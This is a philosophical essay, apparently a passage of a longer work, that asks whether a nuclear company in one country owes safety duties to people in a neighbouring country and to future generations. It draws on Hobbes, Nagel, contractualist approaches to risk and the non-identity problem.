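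A follower of Thomas Hobbes would reject premise 2. Hobbes held that without a common power there is no law, and that without law nothing is unjust. On this view, because A and B have no common sovereign, the company would do the people of B no injustice by endangering them. This was true even before the repeal, although disobeying the statute might have wronged the people of A. The philosopher Thomas Nagel's modern version is compatible with the premise, because it concerns socioeconomic justice and still includes a basic duty not to harm foreigners.

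Hobbes's own view is consistent, but it implies that A's army could shell villages in B without doing the villagers any injustice, which few people would accept. His reasons for it also apply poorly to the company. He thought that people without a sovereign could work out what peace requires, but that anyone who acted on it alone would become easy prey for the rest. A company that maintains its containment wall loses some money but does not expose itself to attack from B.

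Someone who accepts the repeal argument's conclusion but asks how much it establishes is harder to answer. The argument does not determine how much risk to the people of B is too much, or whether the duty requires a second wall. It counts against the ground claim, that law creates the duty, but leaves the content and enforcement claims open.

### Giving outsiders a say

Someone who wants to base the duty on law could respond by proposing to include the people of B in A's lawmaking. On Christiano's theory, citizens should follow democratic laws because everyone had an equal say in making them. If the people of B had a say in A's safety law, the company would owe it to them, as well as to its fellow citizens, to follow that law.

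One basis for including foreigners and future people is the all-affected principle, which holds that people should be able to influence the collective decisions that affect them (Fung and Gray, *The All-Affected Principle*, 2024). The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this principle would include nearly everyone in the world on nearly every question. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are and what is on the agenda. To avoid this circularity, the principle would have to include everyone whom any possible decision could affect.

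*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one but concludes that the principle is then useless for its original purpose of determining the boundaries of electorates. It also questions whether votes should be equal if they are based on interests. A farmer who lives beside the reactor has more at stake than a shopkeeper at the other end of the country.

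In *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, Hultin Rosenberg (2020) proposes a narrower version of the principle, which includes only people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and the capacity to make. This test seems sensible for the reactor. State A can license it, and engineers can predict where the wind would carry a leak, so the people living there would have a claim to be included.

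Goodin has since explained why territorial electorates once made sense, in a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray 2024). People who live close together tend to affect one another often, seriously and on many matters, so it was reasonable for them to make decisions together. In a closed society, such as Japan just before Commodore Perry arrived, a state's decisions affected only the people in its territory, and its laws bound only them. Today, states affect distant people through war and trade, and they also claim to bind some foreigners by law. Many states, for example, make it a crime for anyone, anywhere, to plan a terrorist attack. Goodin suggests that foreigners could vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them, since federal systems already divide up subjects in a similar way.

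This would be difficult to organise. *Equity Social Justice and the All Affected Principle* answers such worries by treating the principle as a claim about who is entitled to be included, not as a plan for running a state. The reply is fair, but being entitled to a say does not help the people of B until some institution gives them that say.

Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argues from coercion rather than from effects. He holds that a democratic state must justify coercion to everyone it coerces, which means giving them a chance to take part in the decision as free equals. Since border controls coerce foreigners as well as the state's own members, he concludes that the state must justify those controls to foreigners too and has no right to decide on them alone.

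Abizadeh singles out coercion because it subjects one person to another's will. He thinks this infringes people's autonomy even if they still have plenty of good options, and therefore always needs a justification. Defenders of closed borders usually answer that a democratic people has a right to govern itself. He replies that they are assuming an answer to the question of who belongs to the people, which they need to prove. A vote cannot settle that question, because someone would first have to decide who may vote.

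The political theorist David Miller, in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), argues that border controls prevent people from entering a country without coercing them. In his view, being kept out of one country limits a person's freedom but need not undermine their autonomy, so it does not entitle them to a vote. The distinction is reasonable in principle, though it is less convincing for a refugee who has nowhere else to go. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* objects instead that a state owes democratic justification only to people subject to its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. That condition would exclude many of the foreigners Abizadeh wants to include.

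Even if Abizadeh is right about borders, his argument does not apply directly to the reactor. A leak would endanger people in B, but it would not coerce them. If A then closed its border to families fleeing the contamination, it would owe them a justification for the closure, but this would not show that A had owed them a safe reactor.

People not yet born cannot take part in decisions made now. Abizadeh contrasts democratic justification with liberal justification, which requires only that a state could justify its power to each person in view of their interests. The liberal standard could include future people, but it does not give them any control over the law.

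More importantly, giving outsiders a say cannot explain why A owes them anything. If A ought to give the people of B a say because A's decisions affect them, A has this duty before it changes its electoral law. The all-affected principle and Abizadeh's argument therefore both rely on a moral duty to outsiders that A's law did not create.

### How law makes a duty definite

Law can still do a lot for outsiders even if it is not the source of the duty to them. Thomas Aquinas held that human laws derive from natural law in two ways. Some are conclusions from it, such as the ban on killing, which follows from the principle that one should harm nobody. Others fill in details that natural law leaves open. In Aquinas's example, natural law requires that wrongdoers be punished but does not specify the punishment. John Finnis has defended a modern version of this idea.

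A containment standard mostly fills in the details of a duty the company already has. The company must not expose its neighbours to too much danger, and the regulator turns this into a required wall thickness and a maximum leakage rate. On Raz's service conception, the regulator can have authority over these details if following its standard helps the company do what it already owed to others.

Law also settles disagreements. As Waldron points out, there is often more than one just arrangement, but people still have to choose one. Driving on the left is as fair as driving on the right, and a tax on consumption can have the same overall effect on the distribution of wealth as a tax on earnings. Suppose an engineer at one plant wants a thicker wall, and an engineer at another would rather spend the money on emergency cooling. If the plants share a fire brigade, preparing for the same kind of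 accident may matter more than which engineer is right.

But A and B may set different limits. Suppose A tolerates a one in a hundred thousand chance of a major leak each year, and B only one in a million. Both limits could be reasonable. The company can tell A's citizens that their own institutions chose the higher limit, but it cannot say this to a farmer in B.

Private international law offers a partial model for dealing with this. Its rules determine which country's courts will hear a dispute involving people from two countries. Waldron thinks these rules can be somewhat arbitrary and still justified, and that a foreigner should accept the court's decision if it is reached justly. A and B could similarly agree on whose safety limit applies near the border. A cannot settle this by its own statute, because B has an equally good claim to set the limit.

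A cannot make such an agreement with future people, so it cannot claim that they accepted the risk. It can still choose a limit for them and avoid decisions that would make the limit hard to change, for example by storing waste where later engineers can reach it.

### Assurance and a game between two companies

A person's duties of justice may depend on what others will do. Waldron gives the example of a donor who thinks a single gift would do little to relieve world poverty but would see more point in giving if nearly everyone else did too. An institution with authority over many people can assure the donor that others will contribute. Companies have a further problem, because one that takes expensive precautions may lose business to a rival that does not.

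Suppose two companies must each decide whether to be careful or careless. The table shows one company's profit, and the other's follows the same pattern.

| The company's choice | If the rival is careful | If the rival is careless |
|---|---:|---:|
| Careful | 3 | 0 |
| Careless | 4 | 1 |
| Careless, with a fine of 2 | 2 | −1 |

Without the fine, a company earns more by being careless whatever its rival does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival is careless. If both companies care only about profit, both will be careless and earn 1 each, although they could have earned 3 each by being careful. The fine reduces a careless company's profit to 2 if the rival is careful and −1 if the rival is careless, so being careful is more profitable in both cases. Any fine above 1 would be enough, because a company never gains more than 1 by being careless.

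Now suppose that the rival is in B and only the company in A has to pay the fine. The company in A then does best by being careful and earns 0, while its rival still does best by being careless and earns 4. Without the fine, each would have earned 1. So A's law makes its own company worse off and its foreign competitor better off, which gives the company a reason to lobby for repeal.

The profits in the table do not include the harm to people living nearby. The company in A still has a duty to them even if its rival is careless, though the lost business may affect how much we can reasonably expect it to spend on precautions. The fine would also work on managers who recognised no moral duties, so its effectiveness supports the enforcement claim but not the ground claim.

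Some managers might need assurance more than punishment. Suppose they so dislike taking advantage of a careful rival that the profit of 4 is worth only 2 to them. They will then be careful if they expect the rival to be careful, because 3 is more than 2, and careless if they expect the rival to be careless, because 1 is more than 0. If both companies have such managers, a law that each expects the other to obey can move them from 1 each to 3 each, and the regulator may never have to collect a fine.

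### An experiment on future generations

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested whether people would leave resources for others who could not repay them. Groups of five players, called generations, took turns drawing from a common pool of 100 units. Each player could take up to 20. If a generation took 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next one; otherwise, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow, so a game lasted five generations on average.

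In the first version, players decided individually how much to take. The researchers started 20 games. Although 68 per cent of players took no more than their fair share of 10 units, only four of the 18 games that went on to a second generation still had a full pool. Two full pools reached the third generation and none reached the fourth. One greedy player could ruin a pool, because if four players took 10 units each and one took 20, the total was 60.

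In another 20 games, the players voted on how much to take, and each received the median of the five votes. If three players voted for 10 and two for 20, each got 10 and the pool refilled. All 20 pools survived until the games ended. Voting still worked fairly well when the researchers made another generation less likely or required the players to leave more in the pool.

Hauser and colleagues give two explanations for why the vote worked. It let a majority restrain the greedy players, and it reassured people who were willing to share that others would not make their sacrifice pointless. The proportion of players choosing 10 units or fewer rose to 88 per cent, which fits the idea that some of them had needed that reassurance. A selfish player would still have voted to take everything, because later groups could neither reward nor punish anyone.

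An Oxford Uehiro Centre post on the research leaves open whether voting made more people feel responsible for the future or gave those who already felt responsible the confidence to act. In both versions most players were willing to leave enough for the next group, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that people need a binding rule to recognise a duty to their successors. It much better supports the idea that they need one to act on that duty successfully. But the players knew exactly how much they could safely take, which companies and regulators often do not.

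Hauser and colleagues also report that, across 128 countries, more democratic states tend to have more sustainable energy policies. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a correlation between countries cannot show that democracy causes the better policies.

The researchers then tried a vote that bound only some of the players. Three members of each group had to accept the median of their own votes, while the other two took whatever they liked without learning the result. If the three voters took 10 units each, the other two could take only 20 between them without destroying the pool. This version did significantly worse than the full vote. The researchers also simulated 10,000 pools by repeatedly sampling the players' decisions. After 15 generations, 84 per cent of the pools survived under the full vote and 1.5 per cent under the partial vote.

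Hauser and colleagues compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty that did not bind every country. A safety law that covers the company in A but not its rival in B has the same weakness if either company could contaminate the valley. Later generations had no vote in any version of the game. They depended on a majority of the people before them being willing to leave enough, and on a rule that also bound the minority.

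## What do we owe people in other countries without a shared state?

No authority could make every country join the Kyoto Protocol, and none can make countries A and B adopt the same standard for reactors. This may be only a practical difficulty, but some philosophers hold that full justice can exist only among people who share a sovereign, an authority that has the final say over them and can enforce its decisions. If they are right, perhaps the people of B can hope for A's kindness but cannot demand a safe reactor as a matter of justice.

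### Justice and the common sovereign

Hobbes argued that nothing is unjust without a common power, and states have no such power above them. He compared kings to gladiators who keep their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. This did not worry him much, because he thought kings still protect their subjects' work, so hostility between states causes less misery than hostility between individuals.

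Hobbes could accept the lack of a state above nations because he thought justice served each person's own interest, and a stable state at home was enough for that. Nagel, in *El problema de la justicia global* (2015), a Spanish translation of his 2005 essay *The Problem of Global Justice*, keeps Hobbes's conclusion that justice requires a state, but not his view of human motives. Nagel argues that even people who sincerely want to treat others fairly cannot create a just distribution of wealth by themselves. Such a distribution depends on property law, taxes and schools, which work only if most people comply for a long time, and which a few rebels can disrupt. He concludes that this kind of justice requires "law backed up by a monopoly of force" (quoted from the original in Valentini's *Coercion and (Global) Justice*).

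People can accept this and still disagree about what it means for foreigners. Cosmopolitans think that everyone owes everyone else fair terms and that states are instruments for providing them, so they see the lack of a world government as an obstacle to something people ought to want. On what Nagel calls the political conception, the demands of socioeconomic justice arise only when people share a state, so their absence worldwide is no cause for regret. Nagel finds the choice difficult but thinks the political conception is probably correct.

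His argument for it has roughly these steps:

1. It is bad luck to have poor parents or few marketable talents. But the resulting inequality is unjust only if people jointly take part in coercive institutions that produce it.
2. A state forces its members to follow its rules. It also makes the rules in their name and expects them to accept its authority when they disagree.
3. This makes the members responsible for what the rules do, so they have standing to ask why they should accept the arbitrary inequalities that result.
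4. No existing institution makes rules in the name of everyone in the world.
5. So foreigners cannot demand equal shares or equal opportunities from a state that is not theirs.

The second step is meant to explain why serious effects on foreigners are not enough. A country's immigration laws can shape a foreigner's whole life, but the country enforces them against him without asking him to endorse them. According to Pomona College's course notes *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), such policies are sufficiently justified if they do not violate foreigners' "prepolitical human rights", which people have independently of any state.

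The notes question the third step. Their author does not see what responsibility for a society's rules has to do with reducing the effects of luck. Two people in the class wondered whether the subjects of a monarchy, who are less responsible for its rules, would have a weaker claim to equality than the citizens of a democracy. Nagel answers a similar question about colonies and military occupations. He thinks a regime that claims authority over people, and not just power, in some sense governs in their name even if they have no part in making the laws. But rulers who claimed only power would then seem to escape the demand for equality altogether, even though their rule is worse.

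Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, reconstructs Nagel's argument using a theory of group agency. On this reading, an inequality is unjust only if somebody is responsible for it. Millions of people can produce an inequality through their separate purchases without any of them being to blame. A group can be responsible instead, but only if it has central procedures for making and enforcing decisions, as a state does. Miklosi still rejects Nagel's conclusion. He denies that injustice always requires a responsible agent and argues that Nagel's own link between authority and justice applies to the system of states as a whole.

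The theory of group agency helps the people of B. Suppose a hundred factories in A each release waste that would be harmless alone but together poisons a river in B. It may be unfair to blame any one factory. But A has the central procedures that allow a group to be responsible, so the people downstream can blame A.

Blake and Rawls reach conclusions similar to Nagel's by other routes. Blake (2001), in *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy*, starts from the threat coercion poses to autonomy. A state that enforces property and tax law has to justify this to those it coerces, so it must care how their shares compare. It lacks the same reason to compare its citizens' shares with those of foreigners, but foreigners' absolute deprivation, such as hunger, still matters.

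Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999) asks what foreign policy a liberal society should have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) sets out his eight principles, which require peoples, among other things, to keep treaties, respect one another's independence, honour human rights and help societies whose circumstances prevent them from having decent institutions. No principle limits inequality between peoples for its own sake, but Rawls would object to inequality if, for example, a people became too poor to negotiate treaties as an equal.

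### What foreigners can still demand

None of these theories lets A do whatever it likes to B. Nagel says states have a right to be left alone only if they do not harm others. He thinks that everyone has rights against violence, slavery and coercion, and that people must rescue those in immediate danger if they can do so without seriously sacrificing their own aims. We need only imagine ourselves in the other person's place to see the force of these duties.

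Nagel also accepts demanding duties to the very poor. According to figures he cites, about a fifth of the world's population lived on less than a dollar a day, while people in rich economies averaged 75 dollars. He says these facts are so grim that justice may be a side issue. Humanitarian duties depend on how badly off people are, not on how they compare with others, and in this case those duties clearly require help.

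Nagel says that people need institutions to relieve famine around the world, but not to avoid violating others' rights. The company can keep the reactor's fuel contained whether or not a world government exists. So Nagel's reason for confining socioeconomic justice to the state does not apply to the duty not to harm. Following a suggestion by the philosopher János Kis, he adds that if a society has done damage that calls for compensation, all its members must contribute, including those who did not cause it.

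He does allow that each society has to settle the precise scope of basic rights politically. This is a problem for A and B, which have no common politics, but it affects what their duty requires, not whether they have a duty.

### The critics of the political conception

*Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?* (Cohen and Sabel 2006) distinguishes weak from strong statism. The weak version says that only people who share a state owe one another equality. The strong version adds that they owe everyone else nothing beyond humanitarian help. Cohen and Sabel argue against the strong version by pointing to bodies such as the World Trade Organization, whose rules countries can hardly avoid. Those who run such bodies may owe the people affected by their rules a hearing and an explanation, even if they do not owe them equal shares. By the same reasoning, a joint nuclear commission could owe people abroad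 more than rescue after an accident.

The philosopher A. J. Julius tries to refute Nagel. Harry (2005), in a blog post named after Julius's paper *Nagel's Atlas*, reports that the paper starts from Nagel's basic assumptions and concludes that justice has global boundaries. Julius thinks that demands of justice can arise when people co-opt one another, which also happens outside states.

Valentini agrees with Nagel and Blake that justice has to justify coercion but thinks they define coercion too narrowly. One agent can coerce another, as when a state threatens its neighbour. A system of rules can also coerce people if enough agents support it, even when nobody is in charge. She argues that both kinds of coercion exist globally, so we need principles for relations between states as well as principles of global socioeconomic justice.

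Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge had argued that world trade is a scheme of cooperation to which Rawls's domestic principles should apply. The British philosopher Brian Barry was not convinced. He observed that people have traded pottery and ornaments since prehistoric times, but we would hardly say that the Beaker Folk and their trading partners formed a single cooperative enterprise.

A leak could kill a farmer in B who had never bought anything from A and whom A had never coerced or co-opted into anything. He would have a complaint even if Nagel were right about wealth.

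Pogge later argued more directly from harm in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), claiming that rich countries harm the distant poor by upholding international rules that foreseeably keep them poor. For example, the rules let whoever seizes power in a country sell its oil and borrow in its name, which makes coups more attractive and leaves the population with the debts. On his view, rich countries are therefore breaching a negative duty (a duty not to harm people), although most people think they have only a positive duty (a duty to help) toward the distant poor.

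It is hard to say how much poverty these rules cause. Rawls thought a country's wealth depended mainly on its political culture and institutions. Pogge also has to say which alternative rules to compare the present ones with when judging whether they make anyone worse off. These difficulties mostly disappear in the reactor case. If fallout from A makes a village in B uninhabitable, the cause is physical and the natural comparison is with the village before the leak. One can therefore reject Pogge's account of poverty and still agree that negative duties cross borders.

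In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant limits cosmopolitan right to the right of strangers not to be treated as enemies when they arrive in someone else's country. They may visit but not settle, and the inhabitants may turn them away if this will not destroy them. Kant used this right to condemn European powers that treated the lands they reached as belonging to nobody.

Kant insisted that hospitality to foreign travellers was a matter of right, not philanthropy. He reasoned that the earth's surface is limited, so people cannot spread out forever and must put up with one another. The same reasoning extends beyond travellers, because people also share the earth's winds and rivers, through which a company can affect people abroad without leaving its own country.

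A strict Hobbesian would still deny any duty of justice to the people of B, and so would a political realist who recognised no norm above the interests of the state. Either might want a safe reactor, but only because an accident could start a war. Philosophers who defend nationalism usually make much weaker claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that nationality has some moral relevance, and that principles of distribution that are right within a nation may not be right globally. Neither claim would justify A in poisoning its neighbours. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effects on everyone's welfare, would count deaths in B fully but let large enough benefits elsewhere outweigh them.

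### A one-in-a-million risk

Everyone may agree that the company must not harm the people of B, but it will probably never harm them. Most safety duties concern harm that may not happen. If people had a right not to bear any risk without consenting to it, nobody could drive a car or cook with gas near a neighbour. But if only actual harm mattered, the company would do nothing wrong by running a badly built reactor that happened not to fail.

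The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests that we may expose someone to a risk if this is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each of them also gets to drive. This principle offers little justification for imposing a risk on people who get nothing from the system that creates it.

Suppose a project in country A imposes a one-in-a-million risk of death on each of ten million people in country B, who gain nothing from it. The expected number of deaths is 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10. May country A go ahead?

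Contractualism is the view that an act is wrong if somebody affected could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed the best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He compares people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up. If a principle would result in one person's death and spare a million others a headache, the million headaches do not outweigh her objection, because it is stronger than any one of theirs. But in the example each person in B faces only a chance of death, and contractualists disagree about how strong an objection this gives them.

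### Judging the risk beforehand

According to ex ante contractualism, we should compare people's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out. Its leading defender is Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*. On this view, the strength of a person's objection depends on how much they can expect to lose. If a woman in B has 40 years left to live, a one-in-a-million risk of death shortens her life by an expected 21 minutes. A man in A who would otherwise have no heating all winter can expect to gain much more from the project, so the view seems to permit it.

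In some cases, the view lets us "count the numbers without aggregating", as Frick promises in the subtitle. If the engineers can halve the risk at no cost, everyone in B has a better prospect, and expected deaths fall from ten to five. We can see that the safer design is better without adding one person's death to another's.

The method works less well in what Frick calls competitive cases, in which some people benefit from a risk that others bear. If a billion people lived in B, the project would kill about a thousand of them, but each person's objection would still be worth 21 minutes, so the view would permit the project just as readily.

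The view also depends too much on what people know. Suppose the project's routine emissions are certain to kill ten people in B who have a rare gene, but nobody knows who they are. As far as anyone can tell, each inhabitant has a one-in-a-million chance of being one of them. If a hospital then identifies the ten, each of them faces certain death, and the view forbids the project. It is hard to believe that identifying them could make this difference. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* makes the general complaint that ex ante views treat irrelevant information about people's identity as morally significant.

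One way to meet the complaint is to distinguish epistemic risk, which reflects our ignorance, from objective risk, which is a chance that exists in the world. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes that only objective risk should weaken an objection. The ten people with the gene would then have full objections even before anyone opened the file. This gives a better answer in the gene case, but it may be hard to apply to reactors, because a hidden crack may already have determined whether one will fail.

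Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that contractualists should abandon the ex ante view because its implications are so hard to accept.

### Judging the risk afterwards

Ex post contractualists consider the harm that people would actually suffer. If the ten million risks are independent, the project will almost certainly kill someone in B. We cannot name the victims in advance, but each will lose their life rather than 21 minutes of it. If the project only makes electricity cheaper in A, nobody there has nearly as strong an objection to giving it up.

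However, the same reasoning seems to rule out air travel, since aircraft occasionally crash on people who have never flown. *The Luckless and the Doomed* treats this as a serious problem and claims only that the ex post view remains viable. Defenders of the view can reply that bans also harm people. If hospitals in A would lose power without the project, the patients who would die have objections as strong as those of the people it would kill in B. This argument could justify some dangerous activities, though probably not all the ones we now accept.

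Suikkanen keeps the ex post view but counts the risks people live under as well as the harms they suffer. The people of B could then object to the danger even if they survived it, and people in A could object to any dangers they would face under a ban. This makes the comparison more realistic, though someone still has to judge how much weight to give a risk that never materialises.

The two views also differ about compensation. Suppose A could spend ten million dollars either by paying a million to the family of each of ten victims or by paying one dollar in advance to each of B's ten million inhabitants. The first scheme gives each inhabitant a one-in-a-million chance of a million dollars, which has an expected value of one dollar, so a simple ex ante calculation treats the schemes as equally good. Most of us think the victims' families have a special claim. *Contractualism and Compensation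 for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view cannot support this conclusion. Even if people preferred the first scheme because they dislike uncertainty, as they do when they buy insurance, that preference would not explain why A would owe the families compensation.

### Ten deaths or ten million

A one-in-a-million risk to each person can be independent of the risk to others, as when each inhabitant might have a fatal reaction to a chemical. It can also come from a single one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that kills everyone.

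| | Independent risks | One shared disaster |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each person's risk of death | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that nobody dies | about 1 in 22,000 | 999,999 in a million |
| Likely range of deaths | 4 to 17 (over 97% of the time) | 0 |
| Deaths if the disaster happens | not applicable | 10 million |

The ex ante view treats the two projects alike, because each person in B has the same prospect under both. A utilitarian who counts only expected deaths will agree.

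What the ex post view permits depends on how much weight it gives improbable outcomes. If every possible death counts in full, the view forbids both projects and almost everything else, since nearly any act could kill someone. The philosopher Michael Otsuka would instead discount an objection according to how unlikely it is that anyone will suffer the harm. When the risks are independent, somebody is almost certain to die, so the objection keeps nearly all its weight, while the objection to the shared disaster shrinks to a millionth of its full weight. The project that could wipe out B therefore looks far more acceptable than the one that will kill about ten people.

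This conclusion is hard to accept. A contractualist who refuses to add up people's objections cannot reply that ten million deaths are worse than ten because there are more of them. But each victim of the disaster loses things that a victim of an independent risk does not. Most people want their children and friends to outlive them and someone to carry on their work. A can also learn from independent deaths. If three people die from the chemical, A can stop using it, whereas a disaster that kills everyone in B leaves no one there to protect.

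### Can a government accept the risk?

Suppose A offers B's government a yearly payment, and the government agrees to let the project go ahead. The villagers near the border still have not agreed to anything themselves. Their position differs from that of a mountaineer who understands the dangers and can hardly complain that her guide took her up a mountain.

Governments constantly decide what risks their people will bear. If B's parliament may license a reactor on its own side of the border, it seems that it may also accept an equally dangerous one on A's side in return for money to build clinics. If B is a democracy, the villagers had an equal say in the decision. A can now tell them that their own institutions weighed the danger and accepted it.

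That answer has limits because, as Nagel says, people do not give up their basic rights to join a political community. A government therefore cannot sell A permission to kill ten named villagers, however good the clinics are. It can more plausibly accept a small risk as part of a bargain that is reasonable for those who bear the risk. On the ex ante view, whether the bargain is reasonable depends on whether each villager expects to gain more from the clinics than the 21 minutes he expects to lose. On the ex post view, it depends on whether the clinics will save anyone from a loss as great as that of the people the project kills.

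Who governs B also matters. Pogge likens a dictator who sells his country's resources to a gang that overpowers the guards at a warehouse and sells the goods. The gang can hand the goods to a buyer, but it cannot make him their rightful owner. Similarly, a dictator can take A's money but cannot release A from its duty to the people he rules. Even an elected government may accept a bad bargain if the country is desperate, and Rawls's concern about inequality between negotiating peoples would then apply.

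### A duty to the nation or to its people

B's government can waive some complaints entirely. If A sends harmless but unsightly dust over an empty desert in B, any wrong is to B as a state. International law mostly treats harm across borders this way, since its no-harm rule requires states to take care not to significantly harm other states. But a danger to people's lives seems to give them a complaint of their own.

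Rawls makes peoples, not individuals, the basic units of international morality. Nagel thinks this is a mistake. In his view, we should respect other societies because we owe it to the individuals in them to let them help themselves collectively.

Nagel's approach has an advantage when people do not fit neatly into any nation. Suppose that stateless families and migrant workers from a third country live in the valley beside the reactor. If the company owed care only to the nation of B, it might owe them nothing, though they breathe the same air as their neighbours. Or suppose the valley is home to a minority that B's government persecutes. The government might want them gone and never complain to A. Rawls could reply that his principles require peoples to honour human rights. But then the company must take care because of these people's rights as persons, not because they belong to B.

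A duty to persons can also explain much of what is bad about destroying a nation. People have an interest in the language, laws and institutions they share. Ten scattered deaths would leave these intact, but a single disaster that killed everyone in B would destroy them. A citizen of B who was abroad at the time would be physically unharmed, but she would have lost her country, and A would have wronged her too.

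## What can ground duties to people who do not yet exist?

The waste that the company buries in country A today will still be dangerous in 200 years. By then everyone now living in A and B will be dead, and other people will be farming the land above the waste. A farmer in B has a claim against the company because he exists now and a leak could ruin his life. The future farmers do not exist yet, so some philosophers conclude that the company cannot owe them anything.

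### How future people differ from foreigners

The farmer in B can repay the company's care, for example by voting for careful reactors on his own side of the border, but people who live long after us cannot repay us for anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* begins with this lack of reciprocity because it seems to exclude future people from any theory of justice as fair terms for mutual benefit.

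Power is also permanently unequal. Unlike B, who might one day become strong enough to threaten A, people living in 200 years will never be able to threaten us. We can poison their water, and the most they can do is damage our reputations or abandon our projects. In *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice*, Cormack (2019) calls what we owe to generations who never overlap with ours the "hard" problem. Overlapping generations raise "soft" problems, such as how to pay for pensions, in which each side can at some point do something for the other.

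The most puzzling difference is that future people depend on us for their existence. Except by killing people, A cannot determine which foreigners are alive today. But a large policy affects who meets whom and when they conceive, and a child conceived a month later would come from a different egg and sperm and be a different child. The European Commission has estimated that Erasmus, the student exchange programme, may have led to more than a million babies. Most of them would probably not exist if their parents had stayed at home. A reactor-building programme would also move workers around, and so affect which children are born.

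We also know less about future people, since we cannot say who they will be. But not every prediction about them is less certain. For example, a steel drum is more likely to have rusted through in 500 years than in 50.

### Can people who do not exist have rights?

According to the will theory of rights, which H. L. A. Hart and Hillel Steiner defended, to have a right is to control someone else's duty. If a company owes a supplier money, the supplier can demand payment or cancel the debt. People who will live 200 years from now can't demand anything from the company or release it from a duty, so on this theory they have no rights against it.

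Raz defends the interest theory, on which a person has a right if some interest of theirs is important enough to put others under a duty. The holder need not be able to enforce or waive the right. The people who will live above the waste store will have an interest in clean water, as we do, so they can have a right that the company not contaminate it.

The interest theory accounts better for infants, who, like future people, cannot waive a duty but surely have a right not to be poisoned. A will theorist can reply that adults have strict duties concerning infants even if infants have no rights, and could say the same about future people. The company would then still have to store its waste properly, but it would not violate anyone's rights if it failed to.

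The philosopher Richard De George objected, in effect, to both groups of theorists that "future generations by definition do not exist now", so they cannot now have rights or anything else. This is true, but it doesn't show that we cannot violate the rights they will have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intergenerational Justice* gives the example of a person who sets a booby trap that will injure people in the future. Suppose the trap goes off in a hundred years and maims a ten-year-old girl. On that day she has a right not to be maimed, and the person who set the trap has violated that right, although she had no rights when he set it.

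Recognising that future people have rights does not commit us to a right to be born. A couple who decide not to have children deprive no one of anything. We also do not need to know who the future people will be. Someone who poisons a well violates the rights of those who drink from it, whether or not he could have named them.

### The non-identity problem

The girl would have existed even if nobody had set the trap. But the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that large policies can change which people come to exist.

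Suppose A must choose between a cautious nuclear programme and a fast one. The fast programme provides cheaper electricity for a few decades but leaves contaminated land and waste that later generations will have to pay to manage. We can measure welfare on a scale where 100 is excellent and any life above 0 is worth living. In 200 years A will have a million inhabitants whichever programme it chooses. The inhabitants will each have a welfare of 70 if A chooses the cautious programme and 40 if it chooses the fast one, but none of the people who would be alive then under one programme would ever exist under the other.

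Most of us think this is a strong reason against the fast policy. But consider this argument:

1. The fast policy wrongs a future person only if it makes that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. If A had chosen the cautious policy, none of the people at 40 would ever have existed.
3. Their lives are worth living, so existing at 40 is not worse for them than never existing.
4. So the fast policy does not wrong any of them.

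Welfare is 30 points lower under the fast policy, but no one is 30 points worse off. In *The non-identity problem in climate ethics*, Nedevska (2019) constructs a similar argument about greenhouse gases without presenting it as sound. She thinks it is mainly useful for showing which assumption each theory of our duties to the future has to give up.

Premise 2 is more plausible for some choices than for others. *Climate change, intergenerational justice, and the non-identity effect* replies to the political theorist Jörg Tremmel, who thinks climate policy has no significant effect on who is born. The paper argues that the effect depends on which two policies we compare, and that it would be very large if we compared limiting warming to 1.5°C with doing nothing more. Similarly, whether A has reactors at all will affect who is born much more than whether its containment walls are one metre thick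 or two. An engineer who hides a bad weld on a waste container may affect almost nothing until the container fails. The people the waste then poisons would probably have existed anyway, and they are worse off because of what he did.

The problem also becomes less serious if the company is still operating when future people are born. Once a girl has been born in the valley, the company can make her worse off by letting the wall crumble. The philosopher George Sher makes a similar argument about historical injustice. People may owe their existence to the expulsion of their grandparents, but they can still complain that nobody compensated their parents afterwards. This argument does not help people who live above the waste after the company has gone out of business, or where the waste has leaked to places nobody can reach.

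### Harm as falling below a threshold

Some philosophers, including Lukas Meyer, reject premise 1. They think we can harm people by causing them to be worse off than they ought to be, even if they could not have been better off. On the threshold notion of harm, an act harms someone only if it causes them to fall below a certain level of welfare, or to come into existence below it, and they would not have been in this state if the agent had not acted towards them at all. If the agent cannot avoid causing such harm, the act counts as harming people only if the agent fails to minimize the harm.

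Whether the fast policy harms anyone then depends on the threshold:

| Policy | Welfare of each person | Threshold at 50 | Threshold at 30 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 20 above, no harm | 40 above, no harm |
| Fast | 40 | 10 below, harm | 10 above, no harm |

If the threshold is 50, the fast policy harms a million people, each of whom can complain of being 10 points below what A owed them, but if the threshold is 30, it harms nobody, even though their lives are the same. The threshold notion shows how A could harm people who owe their existence to its policy, but whether A has harmed them depends on where the threshold is set, and that choice needs its own defence.

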